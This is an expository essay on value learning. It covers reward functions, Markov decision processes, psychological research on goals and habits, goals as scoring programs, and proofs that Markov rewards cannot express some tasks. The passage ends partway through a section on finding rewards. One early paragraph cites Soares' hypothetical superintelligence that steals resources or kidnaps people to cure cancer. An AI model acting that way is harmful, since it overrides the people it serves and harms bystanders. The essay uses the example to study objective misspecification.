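# The structure of human goals and the formal study of goal-directedness in value learning

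## Goals, rewards and the problem of learning what people want

Value learning is the problem of building an AI system that works out what people want and acts on it. The system infers its objective from people's behaviour, choices or words, instead of having designers write it by hand. The approach borrows from economics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions get the highest score. It takes from both fields the assumption that numbers can represent what a person wants.

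Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use an everyday example that is a fair test of the assumption, the goal of running the Boston marathon without getting injured. A friend who hears of this goal can predict that the runner will train, but will lengthen the practice runs only gradually, and will probably take up stretching on learning that it prevents injuries. To share the goal, a machine would have to write down more than "finish the race", because those words don't count against a training plan that damages the runner's knees. "Avoid injury" alone is also not enough, because the runner could achieve it by not running at all.

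*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an example of the same gap on a much larger scale. A superintelligent machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient could steal resources or kidnap people for tests, because the instruction forbids neither. Soares compares the way out with image recognition. Nobody can write down by hand what makes a patch of video a cat, but a program can learn it from labelled examples, and perhaps a program could learn what people value in a similarly indirect way. But a machine could model its designers' intentions perfectly and still do something else, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. The designers therefore also have to build the machine to act on what it infers.

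That leaves open what form the inferred objective should take. Most technical work uses a reward function or a utility function.

### The standard machinery

The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a five-by-five grid. The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the policy in this example, the agent picks a direction at random.

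Most moves earn a reward of 0. Bumping into the edge earns −1 and leaves the agent where it was. Any move from square A in the top row earns +10 and takes the agent to a square on the bottom edge. Any move from square B, also in the top row, earns +5 and takes the agent to a square in the middle row. These rewards are Markov, meaning that each depends only on the latest step.

The return adds the rewards up over time, usually counting later ones for less:

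G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step contributes 8.1 to the return. The value function gives the return an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows its policy.

A square's reward and its value can differ. Square A gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to the bottom edge, where an agent moving at random keeps bumping into the wall. Square B gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because it leads to a square whose value is slightly above zero. The centre square gives no reward, so its value of 0.7 comes entirely from the squares it leads to. Its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75, and discounting by 0.9 brings that to about 0.7.

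A utility function comes from economics and is more general. It assigns a number to a whole outcome or history, and the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write the link between the two as an equation:

U(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) = R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Using a reward function assumes that the value of a whole history is a sum of this kind, with one term per step. Some things people care about are hard to express this way. Keeping a promise is good because of something that happened earlier, so a reward for keeping it needs a state that still records the promise. A utility function over histories avoids this difficulty, but if any such function is allowed, one that gives the highest score to exactly what a person did, and zero to everything else, explains that person's behaviour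 as well as a sensible one does.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning specifies an agent's goal through rewards rather than an explicit label. Sutton generalised this practice in the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time.

In the textbook's examples, a robot in a maze receives −1 for every step before it escapes, a robot that collects cans receives +1 for each can, and a chess program receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The designer should reward the desired outcome and leave the method to the agent. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. Even for a simple goal, a designer can choose the wrong reward. If the maze robot instead receives +1 for escaping and 0 for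 everything else, with no discounting, its total reward is the same whether it escapes quickly or takes an extra hour.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the field's dogmas, but concede that the word is unfair because the hypothesis was meant to organise thinking about goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), aim to specify exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to confirm or refute it. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks.

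Value learning still relies on the hypothesis because, if every goal is a reward function, a program can find out what somebody wants by estimating that function. It can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to work out how to act. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the classic defence of this approach in their work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A program that has learned what a driver is trying to achieve can make a new plan when the road changes, whereas one that only copies the driver's actions has little to go on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, also assumes that a reward function lies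 behind those choices.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still applies the assumption, even to whole systems of human values. It represents them as reward functions and learns them from demonstrations and comparisons, though so far only in two synthetic environments.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such habits are. They read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 87% used utility maximisation in some form, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". The 87% is partly due to the sample, which was drawn from papers that cite four influential works. Most of those works are about learning from human feedback, a method that works by maximising a reward.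 The missing definitions are harder to explain by sampling, although the annotators agreed on that question only about three-quarters of the time.

### Four things that go by the name of reward

Part of the problem is that researchers use "reward" to mean several different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it can refer to what is desirable in itself, a biological signal that drives learning, the usefulness of an intermediate step, or the goal. It helps to distinguish between goals, preferences, rewards and human values.

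A goal is a representation that directs an agent's actions towards some outcomes, and that the agent can combine with other goals and with what it knows. A reward is a number the agent receives for a single step. *Subjective functions* (2025) follows the standard recipe for turning a simple goal into a reward, which gives a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. For goals that are harder to define, the designer has to find something measurable. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a passage in which David Silver and Richard Sutton imagine a user who asks for help with learning Spanish and a reward function that returns the user's exam results. Exam results are good evidence of learning Spanish, but they are not the same thing, because cramming can raise a score without teaching the user much Spanish.

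The size of a reward means nothing by itself either. Adding 1 to every reward in the grid, with γ = 0.9, raises every state's value by 10 but does not change the ranking of policies. This is why Abel and Ho treat reward as something like the grammar of a goal, and look for its meaning in the preferences it induces among ways of behaving.

A preference is an ordering of two options. It may record which one a person would choose, enjoy more, or judge better on reflection, and these can differ. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from developmental psychology. Children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and know that they will receive the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five anyway. A program that inferred their preferences directly from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

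A preference also doesn't include the reason for it. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a woman, Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL program that watches her may well conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding. But Miriam wants the vaccination only because it lowers her chance of catching flu, so for her it resembles the centre square of the grid, which has value and no reward. A utility function can rank both being vaccinated and being free of flu above their alternatives, but it can't represent that she wants one for the sake of the other. This difference would matter if a pill became available that protected her equally well. Miriam would happily skip the injection, but a program that had learned to treat vaccination as rewarding would still arrange it for her.

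Human values are what people care about, including things they have no plan to pursue. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had to run away from one. No behaviour reveals this value, and it was not an active goal before somebody mentioned scorpions. Human values are also different from the "value function" of reinforcement learning, though the two may be related. Sotala tentatively proposes that human values are concepts through which the brain encodes its own value function.

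### What goals do

Abel and Ho name two properties that help distinguish goals from these other things. They think these properties motivate most formal accounts of goals, but deny that the two are necessary and sufficient conditions for something to be a goal.

Goals control rational behaviour. Someone with the goal of running a marathon devises a training plan, eats well, does not skip practice and turns up at the starting line on the right day. These actions have little in common except that each makes finishing more likely. A mere desire may never affect what a person does, and a habit may carry on after it has stopped making sense. Psychologists test whether behaviour comes from a goal or a habit by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops running to the old location, they take that as evidence that it had a goal.

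Goals also combine into new goals, whose effects on behaviour are predictable from their parts. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will keep doing practice runs, but lengthen them more slowly. Goals combine with knowledge in the same way, so learning a fact about stretching can change the runner's routine without changing what the runner wants.

These two properties sit together less comfortably than they seem to. Abel and Ho draw a rat that wants a big yellow cheese. In one situation it also wants a small blue cheese, which makes up goal A. In another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, which is goal B. Picture the big cheese straight ahead, with the blue one off to the left and the pink one off to the right. The best route for A bends left on its way to the big cheese, and the best route for B bends right. Now give the rat both goals at once. Averaging the two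 routes cancels the bends and sends it straight ahead, past both small cheeses. The best route for the combined goal has to visit all three. In symbols, with π* for the best policy and ⊕ for combination:

π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_(A⊕B)

The rat would do better to follow the first policy as far as the blue cheese and then switch to the second than to average the two. But to know when to switch, it would need to know the goal of each policy. A machine that has learned only how a person behaves when pursuing each goal separately has the same problem.

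Rewards are easy to add, but their sum can misrepresent a goal with two parts. Suppose a machine gives the runner's plans +10 for finishing and −5 for an injury. Finishing injured then scores 5 and staying at home scores 0, so the machine will recommend a race that is certain to injure the runner. With a penalty of 20, it will recommend any race that the runner is certain to finish and has less than a one-half chance of being injured in. Both pairs of numbers set a trade-off between finishing and injury that the runner never agreed to. The designer could instead give a single reward for finishing uninjured, provided that the state keeps track of injuries. This captures the goal but hides its two parts. If the runner gives up on the marathon but still wants to avoid injury, deleting that reward leaves nothing to represent the remaining goal.

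Do reward and utility functions lose the structure of human goals, meaning their parts, the reasons that connect them and the ways they recombine? If so, can a formal account of goal-directedness, that is, of when and how far the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, help to recover that structure?

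## How people represent and use goals

Two rats can press a lever for food equally often but for different reasons. One presses because it wants the food, and the other because it has pressed that lever hundreds of times. Psychologists can't tell the rats apart by counting presses, so they change how much the rats value the food and see whether the pressing changes. They call this the devaluation test, and moving the water in a rat's maze is one version of it.

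### Goals and habits

In a typical version, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food pellets. The experimenter then lets the rat eat pellets until it has had enough, and returns it to the lever, which no longer delivers any. The experimenter withholds the pellets because eating them could teach the rat that pressing was no longer worth the effort. If the rat presses less from the start, it must have combined two things it already knew, that the lever brings pellets and that it no longer wants them. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

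Habits develop when the same action reliably brings the same valuable outcome. Otherwise, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals choose actions based on the current value of the outcomes.

The current value of an outcome depends on an animal's experience of it as well as on what the body needs. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for a sugar solution. When experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats did not work any harder for the sugar solution until they had drunk it while thirsty. Rats that went from hungry to full, or from full to hungry, also behaved as before until they had eaten the food in their new state. A program that used the thirsty rats' behaviour to infer their wants would have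 underestimated how much they would like the sugar solution.

The test also works on people. In *Tryptophan Depletion Promotes Habitual over Goal-Directed Control of Appetitive Responding in Humans*, participants saw a closed box with a fruit on the front and learned which of two keys to press. The correct key revealed another fruit inside and earned points. Experimenters later put a red cross on some of the inside fruits to show that they no longer earned points, and participants had to press the key for a fruit that still did. A harder version showed the boxes in quick succession, two seconds each, and deducted points for opening a box with a crossed-out fruit inside. Opening such a box is a "slip of action", because the fruit on the front has triggered the key press regardless of what is inside. Participants relied more on habit when researchers had lowered their tryptophan, which the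 body needs to make serotonin.

Researchers also use time pressure to push people towards habit. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* gave people only 600 milliseconds to respond for this reason. Hurried choices may therefore be poor evidence of what somebody wants.

Devaluation experiments are good evidence that rats and people represent outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them, but they leave open whether a single number could capture what an outcome is worth. A program with a reward function can also pass the devaluation test. If it has a map of its surroundings and a reward of 1 for pellets, changing the 1 to a 0 changes its plan. A program that has stored only how much reward each action led to in the past fails the test.

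### Outcomes that become rewarding

An experimenter can take value away from an outcome, as in a devaluation test, but people can also give value to an outcome that never had any. Most research on animal learning deals with primary rewards, such as food, and secondary rewards, such as money, which get their value by association with primary ones. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* proposes that humans also use a third class of rewards, outcomes that have value because they fit the person's current objective.

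McDougle and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment they first described in *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*. Participants learned either from familiar rewards or from abstract goals the experimenters gave them, and learning looked qualitatively similar in both conditions. The later paper, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, reports that pictures the participants had never seen before could take the place of rewards and produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits.

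Learning this way seems to draw on limited mental resources. The people who learned best from goals also tended to do well on a separate test of executive function, the abilities people use to hold instructions in mind and act on them. Anne Collins, a psychologist at UC Berkeley, suggests that working memory helps define the reward function itself, by specifying which arbitrary outcomes count as success. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since good working memory could also simply help people remember which picture they were looking for. But if Collins is right, complicated goals should be harder to learn from than simple ones. The "compression" in the title of the paper on goal-dependent learning makes such learning easier, because a learner who can reduce "success" to a simpler rule has less to keep in mind.

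These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each person has one fixed reward function. Suppose a picture of a spiral is the target in one round and a picture of a star is the target in the next. A function that depends only on the picture must give the spiral the same value in both rounds. A program that estimated the function from a person's choices over many rounds might estimate a value of about a half for each picture, which is wrong in every round.

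The obvious repair is to include the current goal in the function:

R(outcome, g) = 1 if the outcome matches goal g, and 0 otherwise

This works, but the reward function now contains almost no information about the person. Predicting what they will do next requires knowing which goal they have adopted, and helping them in a new situation requires knowing how they choose their goals. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) treats this as a normal part of human life. It describes people's goals as dependent on context, changing over time, and compositional, meaning built out of parts.

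### Games as programs

A target picture is about as simple as a goal can get. Gareth Wild set himself a more complex goal, which was to park in every space in a particular supermarket's car park. No single moment of parking shows whether he has succeeded, because that depends on which spaces he has already used. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses his project as one of its examples to motivate the proposal that people represent goals as something like short computer programs, each of which takes a record of what somebody did and returns a score.

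To collect goals, the researchers put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks, bins and furniture, and asked them to invent a single-player game that used only what was in the room and had a scoring system. The participants explored the room, described their game in ordinary English, and could then play and revise it. Of the 192 people the researchers contacted, 114 finished. The researchers then removed duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, which left 98 games.

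They then translated each game by hand into a small programming language, which they adapted from one that engineers use to describe planning problems. Every program has "preferences", which describe what the player should do, and a scoring rule. It can also say how to set up the room and when the game ends. In one participant's game, the player throws a ball against a wall and catches or touches it when it comes back. In simplified pseudo-code, it looks like this:

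```
for some ball b and some wall w:

  preference bounce_back =
      once        (player holds b)
      then hold   (player does not hold b) and (b is moving)
           while  (b touches w)
      then once   (player holds b) or (player touches b)

scoring = 1 point × count(bounce_back)
```

The phrases in brackets are conditions that are true or false at a given moment, and the words outside them specify their order. "Once" requires a condition to be true for a moment, "hold" requires it to stay true for a stretch of time, and "while" adds something that must happen during that stretch. The scoring rule counts how often the whole sequence occurs. As with keeping a promise, a Markov reward would work here only if the state recorded earlier events, in this case whether the ball had hit the wall.

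Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different components in the games people invented, ignoring which particular object each one refers to. The most common, which describes a ball moving while nobody holds it, appears 62 times. The five most common account for 47.5% of all uses, and half of the 126 appear only once. People apparently invented new games largely by recombining familiar parts and adding something of their own. They also used common sense about objects without being prompted. Several people proposed stacking blocks and a few suggested throwing them, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

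Since the researchers wrote the programs, they could have found structure they had put there themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), includes a partial check of the programs against recordings of what the participants did in the room. Of the 98 people, 86 satisfied at least one part of the program for their own game, and 56 satisfied every part. This suggests that most translations captured something the participants were trying to do. It is weaker evidence about the details, because people might fail at their own game or satisfy part of a wrong translation by accident.

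### Generating new goals

If people do build goals out of parts, a program that recombines the same parts should be able to produce goals that look human. Davidson and colleagues built one, the Goal Program Generator. It needs a way to judge whether a game looks human, so they described each game by 89 features, such as its length and whether its parts refer to the same objects. They then made 1,024 damaged copies of every real game by deleting a random piece of its program and growing a random replacement. The judging function is a weighted sum of the features,

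f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) lists the features of game g and θ their weights. Training adjusted the weights so that the real games scored higher than the damaged ones.

The generator starts from random programs and repeatedly changes them or swaps pieces between them. It sorts games into 2,000 niches by features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking they involve, and keeps the highest-scoring game in each. The participants' games fall into only 47 of those niches. The researchers call a generated game "matched" if it shares a niche with a human one, and "unmatched" otherwise.

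A fresh group of 100 people then rated 30 games of each kind, without knowing where they came from. They gave each game a score from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. These are the average scores on four of them:

| Quality | People's games | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

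The raters' scores for matched games did not differ significantly from those for people's games on any of the seven qualities. The matched games weren't just copies. When the researchers checked which recordings of play satisfied each game, fewer than a quarter of the matched pairs shared more than half of their relevant recordings. But people's games scored only 2.81 for being human-like, slightly below the middle of the scale, and the raters often disagreed with each other. Because the raters didn't recognise people's games very well, it was easier for the matched games to be indistinguishable from them.

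The unmatched games are in some ways more informative. Raters found them harder to understand, less fun to play or watch, and less human-like. One of them awards 40 points for each ball in a bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the bin, plus a point for every ball thrown. Each part makes sense, but it's hard to see why anyone would want to combine them.

A language for goals allows a huge number of combinations, most of them incoherent. When the researchers drew more than six million programs at random from their grammar, only 11 passed a basic check for coherence. Of the generated games, 76% contained only parts that some participant had managed to carry out, but this fell to 29% without the features that estimate what is physically possible. A value learner that represented goals as programs would need similar knowledge of which combinations people are likely to care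 about, because the grammar does not supply it.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

People also seem to use structured goals when they interpret somebody else's behaviour. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, modelled this with a grammar that joins simple goals by "and", "or" and "then". An agent might want either coffee and milk, or just tea, and then a scone. There are three ways to satisfy this desire, since the agent can get the coffee and milk in either order. The model assumes that the agent usually picks a way that costs little effort, and then works backwards from the observed actions:

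p(desire | actions) ∝ p(actions | desire) × p(desire)

The last term gives shorter desires a higher probability. The term before it measures how likely somebody with that desire would be to act this way.

To test the model, the researchers showed 33 people 19 pictures of an agent travelling to one or more of three places over one or two days. The participants rated how likely the agent was to have each of three desires. In one picture, the agent goes to A and then to C, though it could just as easily have gone to C first. The desires "A and C" and "A then C" fit this behaviour equally well and are equally short. But somebody who didn't care about the order would have had an even chance of starting with C, so the model gives "A then C" a higher probability. The participants also rated it as more likely, and they became more confident that the order mattered when the agent did the same thing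 on a second day.

Across all the pictures, the model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's judgements. A simpler model, which ignored effort and scored desires only on whether they were short and compatible with the actions, reached 0.80. This supports the idea that people expect others to act efficiently. It doesn't directly test whether people need structured goals to explain behaviour, because both models used the same grammar. The participants also judged desires that the full model had already ranked as its top three.

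In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) tried a similar inference with goals that people had made up. In a game resembling Angry Birds, participants launched a ball among bins, portals and conveyor belts. They invented 394 goals, assigned points to achievements, and recorded at least six attempts at each goal. A launch consists only of a power and an angle, so the researchers could score all 36,000 possible launches under each goal. They assumed that people tend to pick launches at or near high-scoring ones, and asked which goal made a participant's attempts most likely.

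The method identified the right goal more often than chance from lists of two to eight goals, but the right goal was always on the list. A system that assists somebody in daily life usually has no such list, so it has to come up with the candidates as well as choose between them.

### How far the games generalise

Games are convenient for studying goals because players agree on what counts as success, but many important goals lack that agreement. Davidson and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. Different people mean different things by it, and the same person may work out what they mean only while pursuing it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such a goal might correspond to a range of programs with different probabilities.

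The way they collected the games also favours goals that fit the language. They required a scoring system, left out two games that were too complex to model, and excluded descriptions that needed too much interpretation. Each person contributed only one game to the bedroom study, so it shows that different people reuse the same parts, but not whether one person builds a career plan out of the same parts as a holiday plan.

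A more basic objection is that a program that returns a score is still a kind of reward function. It is more flexible than the usual kind because it scores a whole history of behaviour. It also keeps the parts of a goal separate until the scoring rule combines them, so a runner who gives up on the marathon could delete that part and keep the one about avoiding injury. But combining the parts into one number can hide differences between outcomes. In one of the ball-launching goals, the player gets 10 points for landing in the top bin, 5 for clearing the conveyor belts without touching the portal, and −5 for hitting the portal. A shot that hits the portal and still lands in the top bin scores 5, the same as a shot that clears the belts and misses the bin, though the participant may never have thought of the two as equally good.

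In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) themselves criticize turning every goal directly into a reward function. Together, the studies are good evidence that people compose goals and put their parts in order. They are weaker evidence that people's goals include scores, because the experimenters asked for scores.

### What a goal makes a person notice

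In the accounts so far, the goal is separate from the description of the world. The pseudo-code is written in terms of given balls and walls, and the grammar of desires starts with a fixed set of places. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that the goal determines which differences in the world a person represents at all. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and whether the light is green, while someone trying to hail a taxi on the same road needs to know which approaching cars are taxis and whether they are free.

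Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. If the goal ranks two distributions equally, the person can treat them as the same. They call each group of equally ranked distributions a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. In their example, six routes lead from home to a park. For somebody who only wants to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If the person also wants a coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass a café and those that don't.

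A program that describes a walk only by its destination will treat the café route as a pointless detour, and may infer that the walker plans badly or enjoys walking. No reward function over destinations can correct this mistake, because the program describes both routes identically, and the walker cared about the difference between them.

Amir and colleagues also predict that an agent with telic states would learn some tasks faster than a standard one. They imagine a rat that must visit several places in order, with time limits in between, before it gets food. They argue that a standard agent would need an enormous set of states to record which places it had visited and when. This seems overstated, since a counter for the rat's progress and a clock would be enough. However, a designer would have to know the goal already to choose those two things to record, which supports their main point.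 Their prediction also assumes, though, that the rat starts with a detailed representation of its goal, and getting one may be the hardest part of the task. They call their predictions about the brain speculative, and the framework is mainly a new way to describe goal-directed learning, not evidence that people learn this way.

### Intentions that settle later choices

Goals also differ from preferences in that a person who adopts a goal becomes committed to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a commitment and can't be reduced to a combination of desires and beliefs. A person deciding what to do weighs a desire against other considerations. Once they form an intention, the matter is settled, and they will not normally reconsider it without a good reason.

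Someone who intends to run the Boston Marathon faces further questions, such as how to train and where to stay. The intention also rules out some options in advance, like attending a friend's wedding abroad on the same weekend. The runner doesn't need all the answers at once, because plans can start out incomplete. But the runner's intentions have to be consistent with each other, and never doing anything about getting to Boston would be a mistake for the runner, though not for someone who merely wishes to run there.

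This creates a problem for a program that infers utilities from choices. Suppose the runner finds the Boston and Chicago marathons equally attractive, has time for only one, and picks Boston more or less at random. A week later someone offers a place in Chicago, and the runner turns it down. The program will infer that the runner prefers Boston. If it then signs the runner up for Boston again the following year, it will be acting on a preference the runner never had.

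A defender of utility functions can reply that the runner had good reasons to refuse. Changing plans takes time, and perhaps the hotel was already booked. Bratman himself argues similarly that people need intentions because they have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their future selves. So intentions might be a sensible way for a person with limited time to get what they want. The value learner still has to distinguish choices that show what the person likes from those that only carry out an earlier decision.

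*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that the brain selects a goal in one phase and pursues it in another, effectively using a different value function in each. Reasoning backwards from a goal to the actions that achieve it takes less computation than imagining the results of every available action. If the two-phase hypothesis is right, it would explain why people sometimes persist with things they would not have chosen in advance. Somebody who watches a runner limp through the last mile of a marathon may therefore overestimate how much pain the runner would have accepted when signing up.

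## What a single reward function cannot express

Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, including some that take only a sentence to describe. What this means for human goals depends on when a reward counts as "expressing" a task, and researchers have used two tests for that.

### Two tests

Under the weaker test, a reward expresses a task if the behaviour somebody wants earns the highest expected return. A designer can easily pass this test for any stationary deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, by giving a reward of 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for every other action. The policy then earns 0, and any policy that departs from it in a state it reaches earns less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, conclude that this test makes the question of what rewards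 can express rather trivial.

A reward of this kind is a poor record of what somebody wants. Suppose the policy is a robot's route to the kitchen to make tea. Pausing for a moment lowers the robot's reward by 1, and so does stepping on the cat. The equal penalties make no difference if the robot follows the route perfectly, but in complicated environments training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly.

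For this reason Skalse and Abate mainly use a stronger test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies as the task does. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start, then

π₁ is better than π₂ exactly when J(π₁) > J(π₂)

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses the same test to compare 17 ways of writing objectives, for much the same reason. The test is so strict that a reward can fail it because of two policies that no training method would ever produce, so a failure is not always a practical problem.

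### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who learns whatever earns the most reward. Alice might think of her task in three ways. It could be a set of acceptable policies, each of which should score higher than any policy outside the set. It could be an ordering of policies, in which she ranks some as great, some as good and some as bad, and doesn't compare the rest. Or it could be an ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions Bob might go through. This kind of ordering can express a task like reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

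They prove in Theorem 4.1 that, for each of these three kinds, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho later restate the result informally as if it held in every finite environment, which is too strong. With one state and two actions, for example, a reward can make either action better or make them equal, which covers every set of acceptable policies Alice could choose.

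Some of the failures are uninteresting. If two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, they always earn the same return, so no reward can rank one above the other. A more interesting example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. Alice accepts four policies: always go up, always go down, always go left, and always go right. No reward that depends only on Bob's square and his move can rank these four above all the others.

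### Why two states are enough

A smaller example makes the reason easier to see. Suppose Bob can be in one of two rooms, left or right, and has two actions, 1 and 2, which both take him to the other room. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in the left room and action 2 in the right room, and the other three policies are named the same way. Alice accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁, which use each action in exactly one room, and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂. Researchers call this the XOR task, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An editor who accepts British or American spelling, but not a mixture, has a similar goal.

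Suppose that Alice has found a reward that makes both of her acceptable policies optimal.

1. The reward depends only on the latest step, so the best return Bob can get from a room does not depend on what he did in the other one. An optimal policy must therefore take an optimal action in each room.
2. Since π₁₂ is optimal, action 1 is optimal in the left room and action 2 is optimal in the right room.
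3. Since π₂₁ is optimal, action 2 is optimal in the left room and action 1 is optimal in the right room.
4. Both actions are therefore optimal in both rooms, which makes π₁₁ and π₂₂ optimal too.

Alice might settle for less, and let her two policies earn different returns as long as both do better than the other two. This doesn't work either. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the left room, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the right room. If Bob starts on the left and γ is the discount rate, then

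J(π₁₂) = (x₁ + γy₂) / (1 − γ²)

and the other three returns have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁) = J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂)

If both acceptable policies did better than both others, the left side would have to be larger. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount rate or the probabilities of moving between the states doesn't help.

The looser requirement helps with some tasks. If Alice accepts every policy except π₂₂, she can give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in both rooms. All three acceptable policies then earn more than π₂₂, although any reward that makes those three tie for first place also includes π₂₂ in the tie.

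### What memory fixes and what it costs

An obvious reply is that the rooms are a bad description of the state. If the state also recorded Bob's last action, Alice could give him a reward of 1 whenever he did something different from last time. He would then do best by alternating between the two actions, as π₁₂ and π₂₁ do. On the grid, she could reward him for repeating his last move. More generally, if a task ends after a fixed time and the state records everything that has happened, the designer can score the whole history however she likes and give that score as the reward on the last step.

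A complete record quickly becomes unmanageable. With two actions to choose from, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions and more than a million of twenty. An agent that treats each sequence as a separate state will hardly ever see the same state twice. Abel and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues avoid policies that depend on the whole history because learning them can be intractable.

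A shorter record is often enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which keep just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. But choosing what to record requires knowing the goal, as it did for the rat with several places to visit. A program trying to infer a stranger's goal lacks the knowledge that Alice has.

The XOR task can also be expressed without memory by using two reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) sets a minimum return for each. Action 1 earns 0 on both rewards, while action 2 earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. A policy is acceptable if its return is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second, so it must use action 2 often enough but not too often. In the two rooms, with γ = 0.9, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable because they earn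 about 4.7 and 5.3 on the first reward and about −4.7 and −5.3 on the second. π₁₁ fails because it earns 0 on the first reward, and π₂₂ fails because it earns −10 on the second.

Miura proves that enough reward functions, each with a required minimum, can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, apart from uninteresting cases like the unreachable state. This may take many reward functions, since the proof uses one for each unacceptable policy, which is closer to listing what somebody dislikes than to explaining what they want.

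### Finding a reward when there is one

Many tasks do have a reward that expresses them, and Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for finding it. For each policy, it calculates how often the policy can be expected to take each action in each state, counting later visits for less. If ρ(s, a) is this discounted count and R(s, a) is the reward, then

J(π) = sum over all s and a of ρ(s, a) × R(s, a)

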